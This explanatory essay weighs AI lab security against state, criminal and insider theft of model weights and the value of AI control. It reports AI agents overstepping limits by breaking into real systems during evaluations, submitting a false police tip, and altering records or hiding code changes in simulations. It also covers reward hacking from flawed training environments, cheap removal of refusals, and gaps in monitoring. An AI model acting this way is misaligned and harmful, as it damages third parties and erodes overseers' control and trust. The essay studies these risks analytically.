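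A third strand was "moonshot" projects, attempts at extreme security that might not work. Anthropic launched two in April. In May it postponed the first deadline from the middle of that month to the end of September, because it wanted the people and money for ordinary improvements. Karnofsky had expressed the same preference. Anthropic also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might exist.

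The projects went better than that suggests. By October, Anthropic had built a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security practices and run real workloads in it to measure the loss of productivity. It did not build the matching physical protection, and the public roadmap does not give the productivity figures. Anthropic plans to run some trained models in isolated environments soon, and it has begun adding other controls from the project to its normal systems. In five months, the company went from doubting isolated networks to preparing to use them for part of its work. RAND's SL5 design likewise covers running models but not training them.

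The plans may still be too slow for the capabilities they are meant to protect. In its roadmap, Anthropic says its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, some months before the deadline for the ordinary improvements. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which the company said on 10 November 2026 that it had met its policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry at this threshold, and its old policy would have implied protection against states at essentially the same level.

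If the old promise had still been in force, Anthropic would have faced the choice Karnofsky feared within nine months of his removing it. The company might have had an argument for delay, because it based its conclusion on what it expects of future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day before reaching that conclusion, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model alone did not meet the threshold.

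The episode also offers some evidence on whether the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Karnofsky predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest about capabilities once an admission carried a lighter penalty, and it has now made a very large admission. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. If METR is right, Anthropic may have been slow to recognise the crossing even without the threat of a pause.

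### Objections to Anthropic's decision

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, had long told Anthropic employees that the company could not keep its promise about security against states. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, he wrote that almost no large computing project has withstood state hackers, and that even an amateur in security like him could see that the company would have to change its policy or destroy itself. He says nearly all the employees he spoke to dismissed this and told him to defer to the company's security chief.

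Habryka thinks the promise misled people outside the company as well. When people told him that the United States had to beat China to powerful AI, he would answer that China would steal the weights. He says they usually replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. He believes some of them would have chosen different strategies if they had known that only drastic measures could keep a state out.

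One commenter with contacts among funders and policy researchers doubted that the policy had been so influential, because they had never heard anyone mention it in many discussions of whether to attempt SL5. Habryka answered that he meant people outside computer security, including leading figures in the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, and some researchers at AI companies. Both sides rely on their memories of private conversations, so it is hard to know how many plans the promise changed.

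The commenters also argued about whether Anthropic had broken its word. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom he quoted, replied that the policy had stated clearly when the company would pause, and that he had never claimed it could not change. He added that such policies were always supposed to work by leading to regulation, which had become very unlikely. Habryka disagreed because he thinks a company that can rewrite a commitment at any time has not committed itself to anything.

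Karnofsky points out that the policy always allowed revisions and that his own earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that it was a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Habryka exempted Karnofsky from the charge of misleading him.

Karnofsky and Habryka both think a fast-moving AI company cannot keep out a determined state in the near future. Karnofsky concludes that the company should do the achievable things well, while Habryka concludes that people worried about AI should stop working on conditional promises and press governments to slow AI development directly. The difficulty of state-proof security is a reason to choose easier measures only if one also believes that slowing everyone down is infeasible.

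Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and they also worried that some might use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding transparency in return. As they studied the policy, they decided it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise that Anthropic would not follow in practice. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

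They gave Anthropic credit for the roadmap and for its new Risk Reports, which cover some models that it uses only internally. But Anthropic sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress. They also argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic's main argument holds, the company should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluding that the company had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models.

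Anthropic has since moved some way towards what Williams and Freund asked for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside evaluators and limit how fast companies may advance. If such laws applied to every leading developer, a company could spend time on security without falling behind its domestic rivals.

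### How well the premises hold up

**The slowdown.** Greenblatt, Karnofsky and Habryka all expect state-proof security to be extremely costly, and nobody in these debates argues that a company could get it cheaply within two years. These are expert guesses, however. Anthropic has tried parts of it and probably has the best data on what they cost, so publishing even rough figures would help others decide. The cost also depends on how a company uses its model. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay observed that a company selling its model to the public has to keep copies in many internet-connected data centres, and that giving this up would cost Anthropic 99% of its income. The number is rhetorical, but securing a model kept for internal research would not mean losing that income.

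Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has promised to protect its models at SL5, which supports the premise. Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Amodei is more hopeful about competition in general. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. But this kind of pressure is poorly suited to security, because recruits and customers can see whether a company publishes its risk assessments but cannot easily see how well it guards its weights. Anthropic also removes details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

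Each company can truthfully say that the others will not protect their weights against states, and by leaving its own weights unprotected, it gives the others a reason to say the same. The claim is still true for a single company deciding today, but a law or a credible agreement could make it false fairly quickly.

**The loss of influence.** A partial test came at the end of November 2026, when Anthropic accepted a delay that its competitors had not agreed to share. Reports differ on what it delayed. *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) says the company put off training its latest model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the model's release and limits on its use by employees. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced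 AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause in general release. The reasons Johnson reports were misuse and the danger that the model would take unauthorised actions such as hacking, and did not include theft of the weights.

Anthropic evidently believes it can delay by some weeks without losing its influence. That is compatible with Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own, since SL5 would take years. But it shows that a company does not lose all its influence as soon as it slows down. Amodei writes that setting an example still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, but less powerfully. The important number is how much influence a company loses with each month of delay, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

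This premise is also the easiest one for a company to use in its own interest. Greenblatt accepts it for companies that really are more responsible than their rivals, but he expects the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way about themselves. A safety team should therefore be wary when its own management relies on it. Amodei's case against stopping rests partly on the need to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. That argument is awkward for a company that cannot promise to keep those states from stealing its models.

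Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic made its models harder to misuse mostly confirms the premise that a small team lacks power. Ten people acting on their own could not have done the work, which required changes to production systems, decisions about which customers to exempt, negotiations with partners who serve the models, and help from many people with other priorities. He thinks it succeeded because the company had publicly declared the goal and an officer with authority kept track of it.

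The same account suggests getting around the obstacle by writing a goal into the company's official policy. Karnofsky believes the old policy pushed Anthropic to build up its security faster. But he began pressing for the new version in February 2025, and it took him a year even though he worked on the subject full-time. He also thinks such policies work mostly through people inside the company who take them seriously. The ten people in Shlegeris's scenario don't have his position and may not have a policy to revise.

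**The value of cheaper measures.** Greenblatt is fairly optimistic about control, even for models that outperform top experts. He gave about a 75% chance that control could justify a fourfold reduction in the estimated risk at a cost a competitive company could bear, and about a 60% chance for a tenfold reduction. These are guesses by someone who works on control, and a fourfold reduction would still leave the risk far above his strict standard. Even so, it would be a large benefit from a measure that does not depend on SL5.

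The evidence on misuse is more mixed. Karnofsky counts Anthropic's filters against requests for help with biological weapons as a partial success, though he is unsure whether they were worth all the effort. Habryka guessed that someone could get past the safeguards of practically any model with about ten hours of work, and that the safeguards would therefore barely hinder a serious weapons project. Other commenters pointed out that the test he relied on involved a chemical weapon, which the filters were not designed to cover. One of the testers said the group later got past the biological filters too, with about 40 hours of work, and that the company fixed the weakness once they reported it.

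Forty hours would not deter a well-organised group, but it might deter many individuals, and the company has a chance to notice repeated attempts. The company has also become better at finding such weaknesses before attackers do. In October, Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best outside testers in all 24 comparisons, taking one or two days instead of weeks or months.

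The argument for putting state-proof security last holds if an hour spent on these measures reduces more risk than an hour spent on keeping states out, even if the measures work imperfectly. No one has published that comparison, and its result depends heavily on what a few people can do about the other three dangers.

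## What can a small team do about criminals, insiders and misaligned models?

A company's security team is probably already working to prevent theft by criminals. The company has weaker reasons to guard against its own staff, and until the summer of 2026 it had few reasons to guard against its own models.

### Theft by criminals

A theft by criminals or activists could spread a model more widely than a theft by a state. A criminal group could use the model, demand a ransom, publish it or sell it, and it would earn more with each new buyer. An activist may want everybody to have a copy. An intelligence service, by contrast, has good reason to keep a successful theft secret.

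Stein-Perlman argued for SL3 on this ground in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). By the companies' account, their best models at the time might help extremists, but not states, make biological weapons, so the danger grew with the number of people who had a copy. He added that a more sophisticated attacker could also let a stolen model spread by selling it, publishing it or storing it carelessly, and that companies avoided discussing this.

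At SL3 and below, RAND mainly advises keeping every copy of the weights in a few closely watched systems, cutting the number of people who can reach them, hardening the software through which everyone else uses the model, and hiring outside testers who imitate real attackers. Anthropic's third-level security standard, as defined in May 2025, overlaps with much of this advice. It covers attacks by activists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets at once. It excludes states that single out Anthropic and about ten non-state groups that can build new attacks around unknown software flaws.

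The standard relies on familiar methods such as encryption, checks on suppliers, traps for intruders and regular testing by outsiders. These require staff but no research breakthrough. Anthropic expected roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related work. In a company of 1,000 people, that would be 50 to 100 people, or five to ten times the size of the small team.

People outside the companies have little evidence for judging how well such measures work. Stein-Perlman compared the companies' claims in 2025 and found only Anthropic's adequate, if true. He believed Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 but thought SL2 too weak for its models. OpenAI did not say which attackers it could stop, and he guessed that it was slightly above SL2. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claimed it could keep out a motivated non-state attacker, which he found very implausible. On the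 day xAI made that claim, news broke that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of conversations with its chatbot.

Two of the best-known leaks of model weights involved no break-in. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. In early 2024, an unreleased model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of one of its early customers. By contrast, the New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal discussion forum the year before and copied details of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems that held its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual.

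There seems to be no public case of criminals breaking into a leading developer and selling or publishing its weights. That is only weak evidence that ordinary security works, since a buyer would keep quiet and a company might not notice the loss. The two leaks suggest that giving the weights to fewer people is one of the cheapest protections.

Even a company that takes security seriously can be slow to do this. In April 2026, Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Over the next few months, the company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. It also blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and made internal services verify one another's identity. A good security team would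 know all these measures, but Anthropic was still putting them in place eleven months after its third-level protections first took effect.

Ten safety researchers would add little to this work directly. They could help by showing when a model has become dangerous enough to need better protection, which security staff are less able to judge.

### Theft by insiders

An employee might steal a model for money, for a rival, out of conviction or under threat. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and software to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The files did not include model weights, but someone with access to weights could try the same thing.

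Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic's third-level standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then widened the exclusion to every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider. "Sophisticated" is misleading here, because it refers to access rather than skill. An employee counts as sophisticated if she has continuing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. An expert hacker on staff without such access counts as a "basic" insider, whom the standard still covers.

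Anthropic gave different reasons for its two capability thresholds. For chemical and biological weapons, it feared that many people would use a model without safeguards, and it thought a general jailbreak of the public version was a more likely cause than theft of the weights. It also thought that relatively few employees could steal a model and that they did not significantly affect the risk. For models able to do an entry-level researcher's job, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which does not depend on theft.

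The reasoning about weapons is weak if the thief publishes the weights. A single employee who puts them online gives everyone a model without safeguards. A company can often fix its safeguards once it learns of a way around them, but it cannot take back published weights.

Stein-Perlman suspected another motive because Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the original standard. He presumed it could not have done so. The timing fits his suspicion but does not prove it.

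He also pointed out that the exclusion reaches well beyond disloyal staff. If an employee can take the weights without anything stopping her, so can anyone who takes over her computer or account, or who gets her to help through bribes or threats. Many attackers can hack an employee by default, so a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. The exclusion therefore weakens the promise to stop criminals and corporate spies, even though the promise still officially covers them.

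Habryka, the critic of Anthropic's promise to keep states out, argued that Anthropic was also breaking this more modest promise. Its models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a senior executive at one of these companies could in principle give that company's spies physical access to the machines. Under the standard, Anthropic promised protection from corporate espionage teams and made no exception for these three companies. An Anthropic employee replied that people with authorised access at partner companies count as insiders, so the standard did not cover them, and offered to push for clearer wording.

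Habryka thought almost nobody would read "insider" that way. He estimated that this reading put 2,000 to 3,000 people outside the standard, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. He didn't think such a theft was likely, and guessed at a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The two sides were arguing about what Anthropic had promised, and neither offered evidence about whether anyone could take the weights.

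The number of people with access matters most for a small team. Reducing it takes almost no money or computing power, but a team of ten could not do it alone. Anthropic made some reductions only as part of a company-wide effort.

### Insiders who misuse the model

An insider can also do great harm without copying anything. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Taking over a country has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Capable AI could do much of their work and might never refuse. Davidson and his coauthors are particularly worried about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person's interests while it appears to serve everyone's.

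The measures that need few resources include recording all internal use of the most capable models, not letting anyone run them alone without the usual safeguards, and having people outside the leadership check new models for hidden loyalties. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) with weaker safeguards. These controls would help against carelessness but might not stop an executive who can order an exception. The company also gives outside testers and some early customers versions of its models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, so some of the people who could misuse a model don't work for the company.

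Nobody has published evidence that these measures would stop a serious attempt, and there may have been no attempts to learn from. The measures are also politically awkward, because the people best placed to seize power with a company's model are its leaders, and the ten depend on those leaders' goodwill. A proposal to monitor the chief executive would probably be rejected. The team might have more success asking for records of all internal use to catch misbehaving models, since Greenblatt expected even colleagues who don't share the team's worries to find such monitoring sensible.

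### Misaligned models

In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered several dangers of misalignment, including a model that alters the results of AI safety research. Its staff already used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data. In simulated case studies, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a change to code, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human to act for them. Acts like these become more dangerous as companies hand more research to their models. Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, according to a list of criticisms discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

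The incidents that became public in 2026 were cruder than this. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated the following month and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organisations, Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

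In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a model called Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those actions affected real people and organisations.

The conditions were unusual. Anthropic's models ran without their normal cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. In the three cases that Anthropic discovered, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The UK institute had deliberately given its model internet access.

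In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken actions it should not have taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the impact was minimal and that these cases were significantly less severe than the earlier ones. Fortune reported that in one case a model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

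Anthropic's explanation of what had gone wrong changed over time. The list that Mowshowitz discusses also mentions a letter to Congress in which the company blamed the incidents on a faulty setup and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. By the end of August, Anthropic blamed both its security and its models. Its preliminary view was that the models had explained away signs that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

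These incidents count as misalignment, but they aren't good evidence of scheming, because nothing in the accounts suggests that a model was hiding a long-term aim. A reckless model is easier to catch than a scheming one that behaves well until it can succeed, so a measure that stops reckless models may fail against scheming ones.

Some of the remedies take little work. Anthropic now asks outside testers to isolate their tests from the internet by default, check the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model explicitly what it may and may not touch, and make sure the task has a solution. A few careful people could write such rules and check that others follow them.

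Removing the causes of bad behaviour from training takes more work. Models learn partly by practising on large numbers of artificial tasks, called environments, and earning rewards for success. If a task has a flaw that lets the model earn the reward by cheating, the model may learn to cheat more generally. Anthropic tested this by training a large model on 80 real environments with such flaws. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and, to satisfy an automated grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly.

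The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the flawed tasks caused the change. It is weaker evidence of how much ordinary training benefits from removing them, because a normal training run contains a much smaller share of flawed tasks. Anthropic believes its work on this problem in the spring is a major reason its public models behave better, but it also suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the summer's incidents.

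Finding incidents afterwards has worked only moderately well. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, dating from January, in a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A small team with enough computing power could run a similar search, but it may come much too late to prevent harm, since the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

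### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that misalignment posed little risk of catastrophe. It said that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely. It also said that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. But it conceded that its models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed.

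METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

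The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication review. Since Anthropic could have blocked the criticisms, they are more informative than the agreement.

In May, METR had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it that the model was not capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. In November, METR again judged the risk from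 automated research to be low, this time with much better access to private data.

Reassurance based on models' limited capability will not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR publication, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A developer may therefore lose its main reason for calling the risk low, and find out late. Control is supposed to limit the risk at that point, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring suggest that it isn't ready.

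This makes control work more urgent, but also means it has probably not yet prevented a catastrophe. Like security against states, it is mainly valuable for protecting later models.

### Is this work cheap?

The affordability argument assumes that a rushed developer can implement these measures even though it cannot implement SL5. Anthropic's record in 2026 is the best evidence of how burdensome they are.

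| When in 2026 | What Anthropic did | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| February | Reversed part of a training run after signs that the model was gaming its rewards | Three days of training |
| April | Stopped all changes to its training environments so that it could repair them | About a month of changes |
| April to early summer | Strengthened security across the company | The normal work of about 150 product engineers and some researchers, and most new product features |
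| August | Added safeguards to its riskier training after the July incidents | Several weeks of that training, with some still paused at the end of the month |
| October | Cut live web access for internal evaluations | Tests that depend on the live web |

These costs, taken from the accounts by Anthropic and Southern, are small compared with the years and tens of billions of dollars that SL5 might take. Anthropic also remained a leading developer throughout, so the assumption holds for a company that wants to do the work.

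It doesn't follow that a small team could do it. If the 150 engineers stayed for two to three months, they did 25 to 38 years of work in total. Ten people would need roughly two and a half to four years to do as much. A small team also could not have stopped changes to training for a month or halted most new features, because only the company's leaders can order that.

Human attention was scarce even with this support. By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. When it checked them during the freeze, it flagged over 10% for problems. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Ten capable people could have helped a good deal with the vetting. They could also have run the experiment with the 80 flawed environments or written the rules for outside testers. A small team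 can find a problem and show how serious it is, but it usually needs someone with more authority to fix it.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. Such incidents change what a company is willing to fund. The pauses in August followed the July break-ins, although the security push in April came before them. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Companies now have a commercial reason to stop their agents from breaking into other people's systems, so other departments may take over some of that work. They have much less reason to look for a model that hides its aims and has caused no trouble, or to limit what their own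 leaders can do with their models.

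## Do stolen weights make other safety work useless?

According to the theft objection, the ten people's work protects very little if a state steals the weights. Suppose they do their job well, and their company can use a model that might be scheming without giving it a chance to do serious harm. A foreign intelligence service could still copy the weights and run them in its own data centre, where none of the team's measures exist.

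Dan Braun, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), made this objection in *In which worlds would AI Control … prevent significant harm?*. When he raised model security with AI safety researchers, they often agreed that it was important but said it didn't really affect their own work. He chose control as an example of work that security does affect. The exchange seems to date from late 2024 or soon after, since one commenter mentions OpenAI's o1, released that September, as a sign of what future AIs would look like.

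### Braun's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. Control deals with models that intentionally try to subvert their developers.
2. Such models will probably be very capable, and could cause significant harm if nobody took countermeasures.
3. The institutions that are best at hacking would probably spend a lot of money and political capital to steal these models, or to steal enough insights to reproduce them.
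4. If they succeed, work on control will not prevent the models from causing significant harm.
5. Current developers are not on track to stop such high-priority operations in the coming years.

Braun concludes that control will be useful in the coming years only if at least one of five conditions holds.

The premise about what control is for is close to what its supporters say, for example in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. But a company can't tell whether a model is scheming, so it would also apply control to models that aren't, and the argument is therefore about every highly capable model. It applies less to the reckless agents of summer 2026, because stopping a company's own agents from breaking into other people's systems is worth doing whether or not a foreign state has a copy of the model.

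States will probably try to steal the best models. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* puts the chance at about 80%, and the chance that models scheme at about 25%, with a question mark after each number. It treats schemers as the greater worry if both happen. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks the most tempting target is an unreleased model that its developer is using to speed up its own research.

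Jeffrey Ladish supported the premise about weak defences in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He once worked on Anthropic's security team and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. He guessed that most leading companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, and expected that states had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets, though from models too weak for the theft to be catastrophic. One of his examples was the F-35 fighter, whose designs the US government had every reason to protect. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure contractors and worked their way in from there. A year later, Brundage, who is more hopeful about security in the long run, agreed that the defences AI companies could afford would not stop sophisticated states in time, and said the companies acknowledged this.

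That premise still looks right at the end of 2026. Anthropic no longer promises to keep states out, and the published plans for SL5 are still designs or partial prototypes. However, a developer that can't stop a determined state may not lose its best model to one. The state might fail, steal an older model, or succeed too late for the theft to matter. Braun's argument depends on how likely a timely theft is, but he doesn't estimate this. He later listed such forecasts among the work he thought might be worth doing.

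If a state can reproduce a model from stolen research ideas alone, even perfect security for the weights would not save the developer's other safety work. Brundage thinks companies cannot protect most of their ideas without unacceptable drawbacks. Protecting the weights would still delay a state that has only the ideas, because it would have to train the model, which takes time and a great deal of computing power. But the easier it is to rebuild a model from ideas, the weaker the case for a safety team to work on protecting the weights.

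Most of the disagreement is about the claim that control can't prevent harm after a theft. Once the weights are stolen, both the thief and the developer have copies of the model. The claim is plausible for the thief's copies, but nothing in the argument shows that it is true of the developer's.

### Would a thief keep the safeguards?

Most control measures don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights, because they are things like limits on what a model may do inside the company and people who check its work.

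Research on open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, helps show what a thief could do, since a thief has the same access. Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that people can modify such models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. According to the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), anyone can trivially switch off a safeguard outside the model, but undoing one trained into the weights takes some work.

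Removing a model's refusals of harmful requests doesn't take much work. Meta had trained Llama 2 with considerable care to refuse such requests, but Ladish's group removed the refusals for a few hundred dollars, using thousands of examples of the unwanted behaviour. Ladish recalled that another group had noticeably reduced refusals, though far from completely, with as few as five examples.

A thief also has a reason to remove the safeguards. Ladish told Filan, in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, that someone who steals a model is presumably behind in the race and wants the most powerful tool available. If the safeguards make the model slower or less useful, the thief would gain immediately by removing them. In his talk, Ladish added that actors who steal models are unlikely to deploy them with extreme care.

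One commenter on Braun's post wondered whether developers could build AI systems that work badly without their safety parts. For example, a model might produce useful content only after receiving approval codes from a second, supervising model. Another commenter objected that a thief would steal the codes along with the weights. The first replied that the example was improvised and that the general idea was to make the parts of a system depend on one another, but nobody in the exchange had a working version.

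### The five conditions

Control needs only one of Braun's conditions to hold:

1. Models that scheme are unlikely to be capable or dangerous enough for the best state attackers to make them a high priority.
2. The only developers that build models that scheme are ones that can stop such attackers.
3. Control is not directly useful in the coming years, but the work advances the field for a time when secure developers build these models.
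4. A stolen model causes significant harm, but there is still less harm than if the developer's copy had broken out too.
5. Whoever steals the model applies strong enough control to it and doesn't misuse it to cause significant harm.

The claim that schemers will be too weak to be worth stealing was true of the models of early 2025, even according to people who work on control. In *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, Shlegeris (2025) said he wouldn't care if someone stole the weights of every current model, or if those models were scheming as hard as they could. He was worried about future models, mainly one that lets an AI company progress as if its staff worked ten times faster. He thought such a model would be a problem both if it was stolen and if it was misaligned, so he doesn't expect the claim to hold when control matters most. The claim has also become less plausible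 since then. Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, and OpenAI has a model that it rates Critical. A model could, for a short period, be able to sabotage research inside its company before foreign governments realise what it is worth, but it would be unwise to plan around such a period.

It is even less likely that only secure developers will build such models, at least for the next two years. Published estimates put SL5 around 2028 or 2029, and several developers without it are already close to the relevant capabilities. That could change later if governments required strong security or took over the most advanced projects. It could also change if AI made defence much easier. Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* suggests this, but presents it as a plausible hypothesis rather than an airtight case,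 and it depends on companies making security a priority.

One commenter on Braun's post combined this hope with the idea that control is an investment in the future. In the commenter's scenario, AI labour improves security, partly by producing mathematical proofs that critical software is correct, until even states can't get in. A company following this plan would need control to safely use models it doesn't fully trust to rebuild its defences, so control would be directly useful before the company was secure. The main problem is that a state that steals a dangerous model before the defences are ready keeps its copy. Still, control research done now seems likely to be of some use to more secure developers later. This is a stronger reason to work on methods that other companies can adopt than on tools that fit only one company's systems.

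The condition about total harm almost certainly holds for anything short of an irreversible catastrophe, because two uncontrolled copies of a dangerous model will generally do more damage than one. Braun notes that the argument is much weaker for models capable of existential harm, because humanity can be destroyed only once. Even then, the argument fails completely only if the stolen copy is certain to cause the catastrophe.

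The last condition is that the thief neither misuses the model nor loses control of it. A state probably would misuse a stolen model by most other countries' standards, because it would want the model for military, intelligence or economic advantage. One commenter thought states were quite likely to meet the condition. Another thought the opposite, but added that what counts as misuse depends on one's values. It is more plausible that a state would keep the model under control, since no government wants to lose power to software. But every thief has to keep control, and the chance that they all do falls as the number of thieves rises.

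### How far the argument reaches

Braun soon widened the argument after two commenters, Zach and Ryan, pointed out that it applies to any safety measure that takes effort to operate. He changed the title and named other measures that a thief can skip as easily as control, including scalable oversight (methods for supervising models on tasks too hard for people to check directly) and monitoring a model through its internal workings.

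Another commenter thought he should have gone further, because the argument applies whether or not a measure takes effort to run, and so also counts against work on alignment. In the commenter's view, even if a developer had aligned its model, theft could lead straight to a war fought with AI. It could also put so much competitive pressure on the developer that it had to build more powerful models that were less likely to be aligned.

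Theft defeats control because the control measures stay with the developer, but an aligned model might keep its aims after it is stolen. The thief can train the model further, but someone who trains a model to stop refusing wants it to obey him, not to scheme. He might still make it misaligned by accident, since careless training can do that. Ladish also doubts that training that is so cheap to reverse could align a very advanced model. But deeper alignment might partly survive a theft, and then the danger would come from what people do with the model.

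War and a faster race would be terrible whatever kind of safety work people had done, so they are a reason to care about security but not a reason to prefer alignment over control or the reverse. If the argument counts against nearly all technical safety work, it implies that the field as a whole puts too little effort into security, not that each team should switch.

It is also uncertain whether weak security speeds up the race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that strong security might encourage racing, because winning is worth more if a rival can't steal the winner's model and end its lead. It doesn't claim that this effect is likely or that it outweighs the benefits of security. The prospect of theft might discourage a developer from racing, but once a theft has happened, the developer has lost its lead and has a reason to hurry.

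### What control still does after a theft

Ryan, almost certainly Ryan Greenblatt, wrote the longest reply. He agreed with much of the argument but did not think theft made control useless. He thought control would help even if the model had already escaped, a situation he called dismal. The table lists the main replies in Braun's thread and the steps each commenter disputed.

| Step in the argument | Reply | What has to be true |
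|---|---|---|
| After a theft, control can't prevent significant harm | The developer still needs honest work from its own copies | There is still time to use that work |
| After a theft, control can't prevent significant harm | Control also keeps a model from gaining power inside the company | A takeover from inside adds to the danger from the stolen copy |
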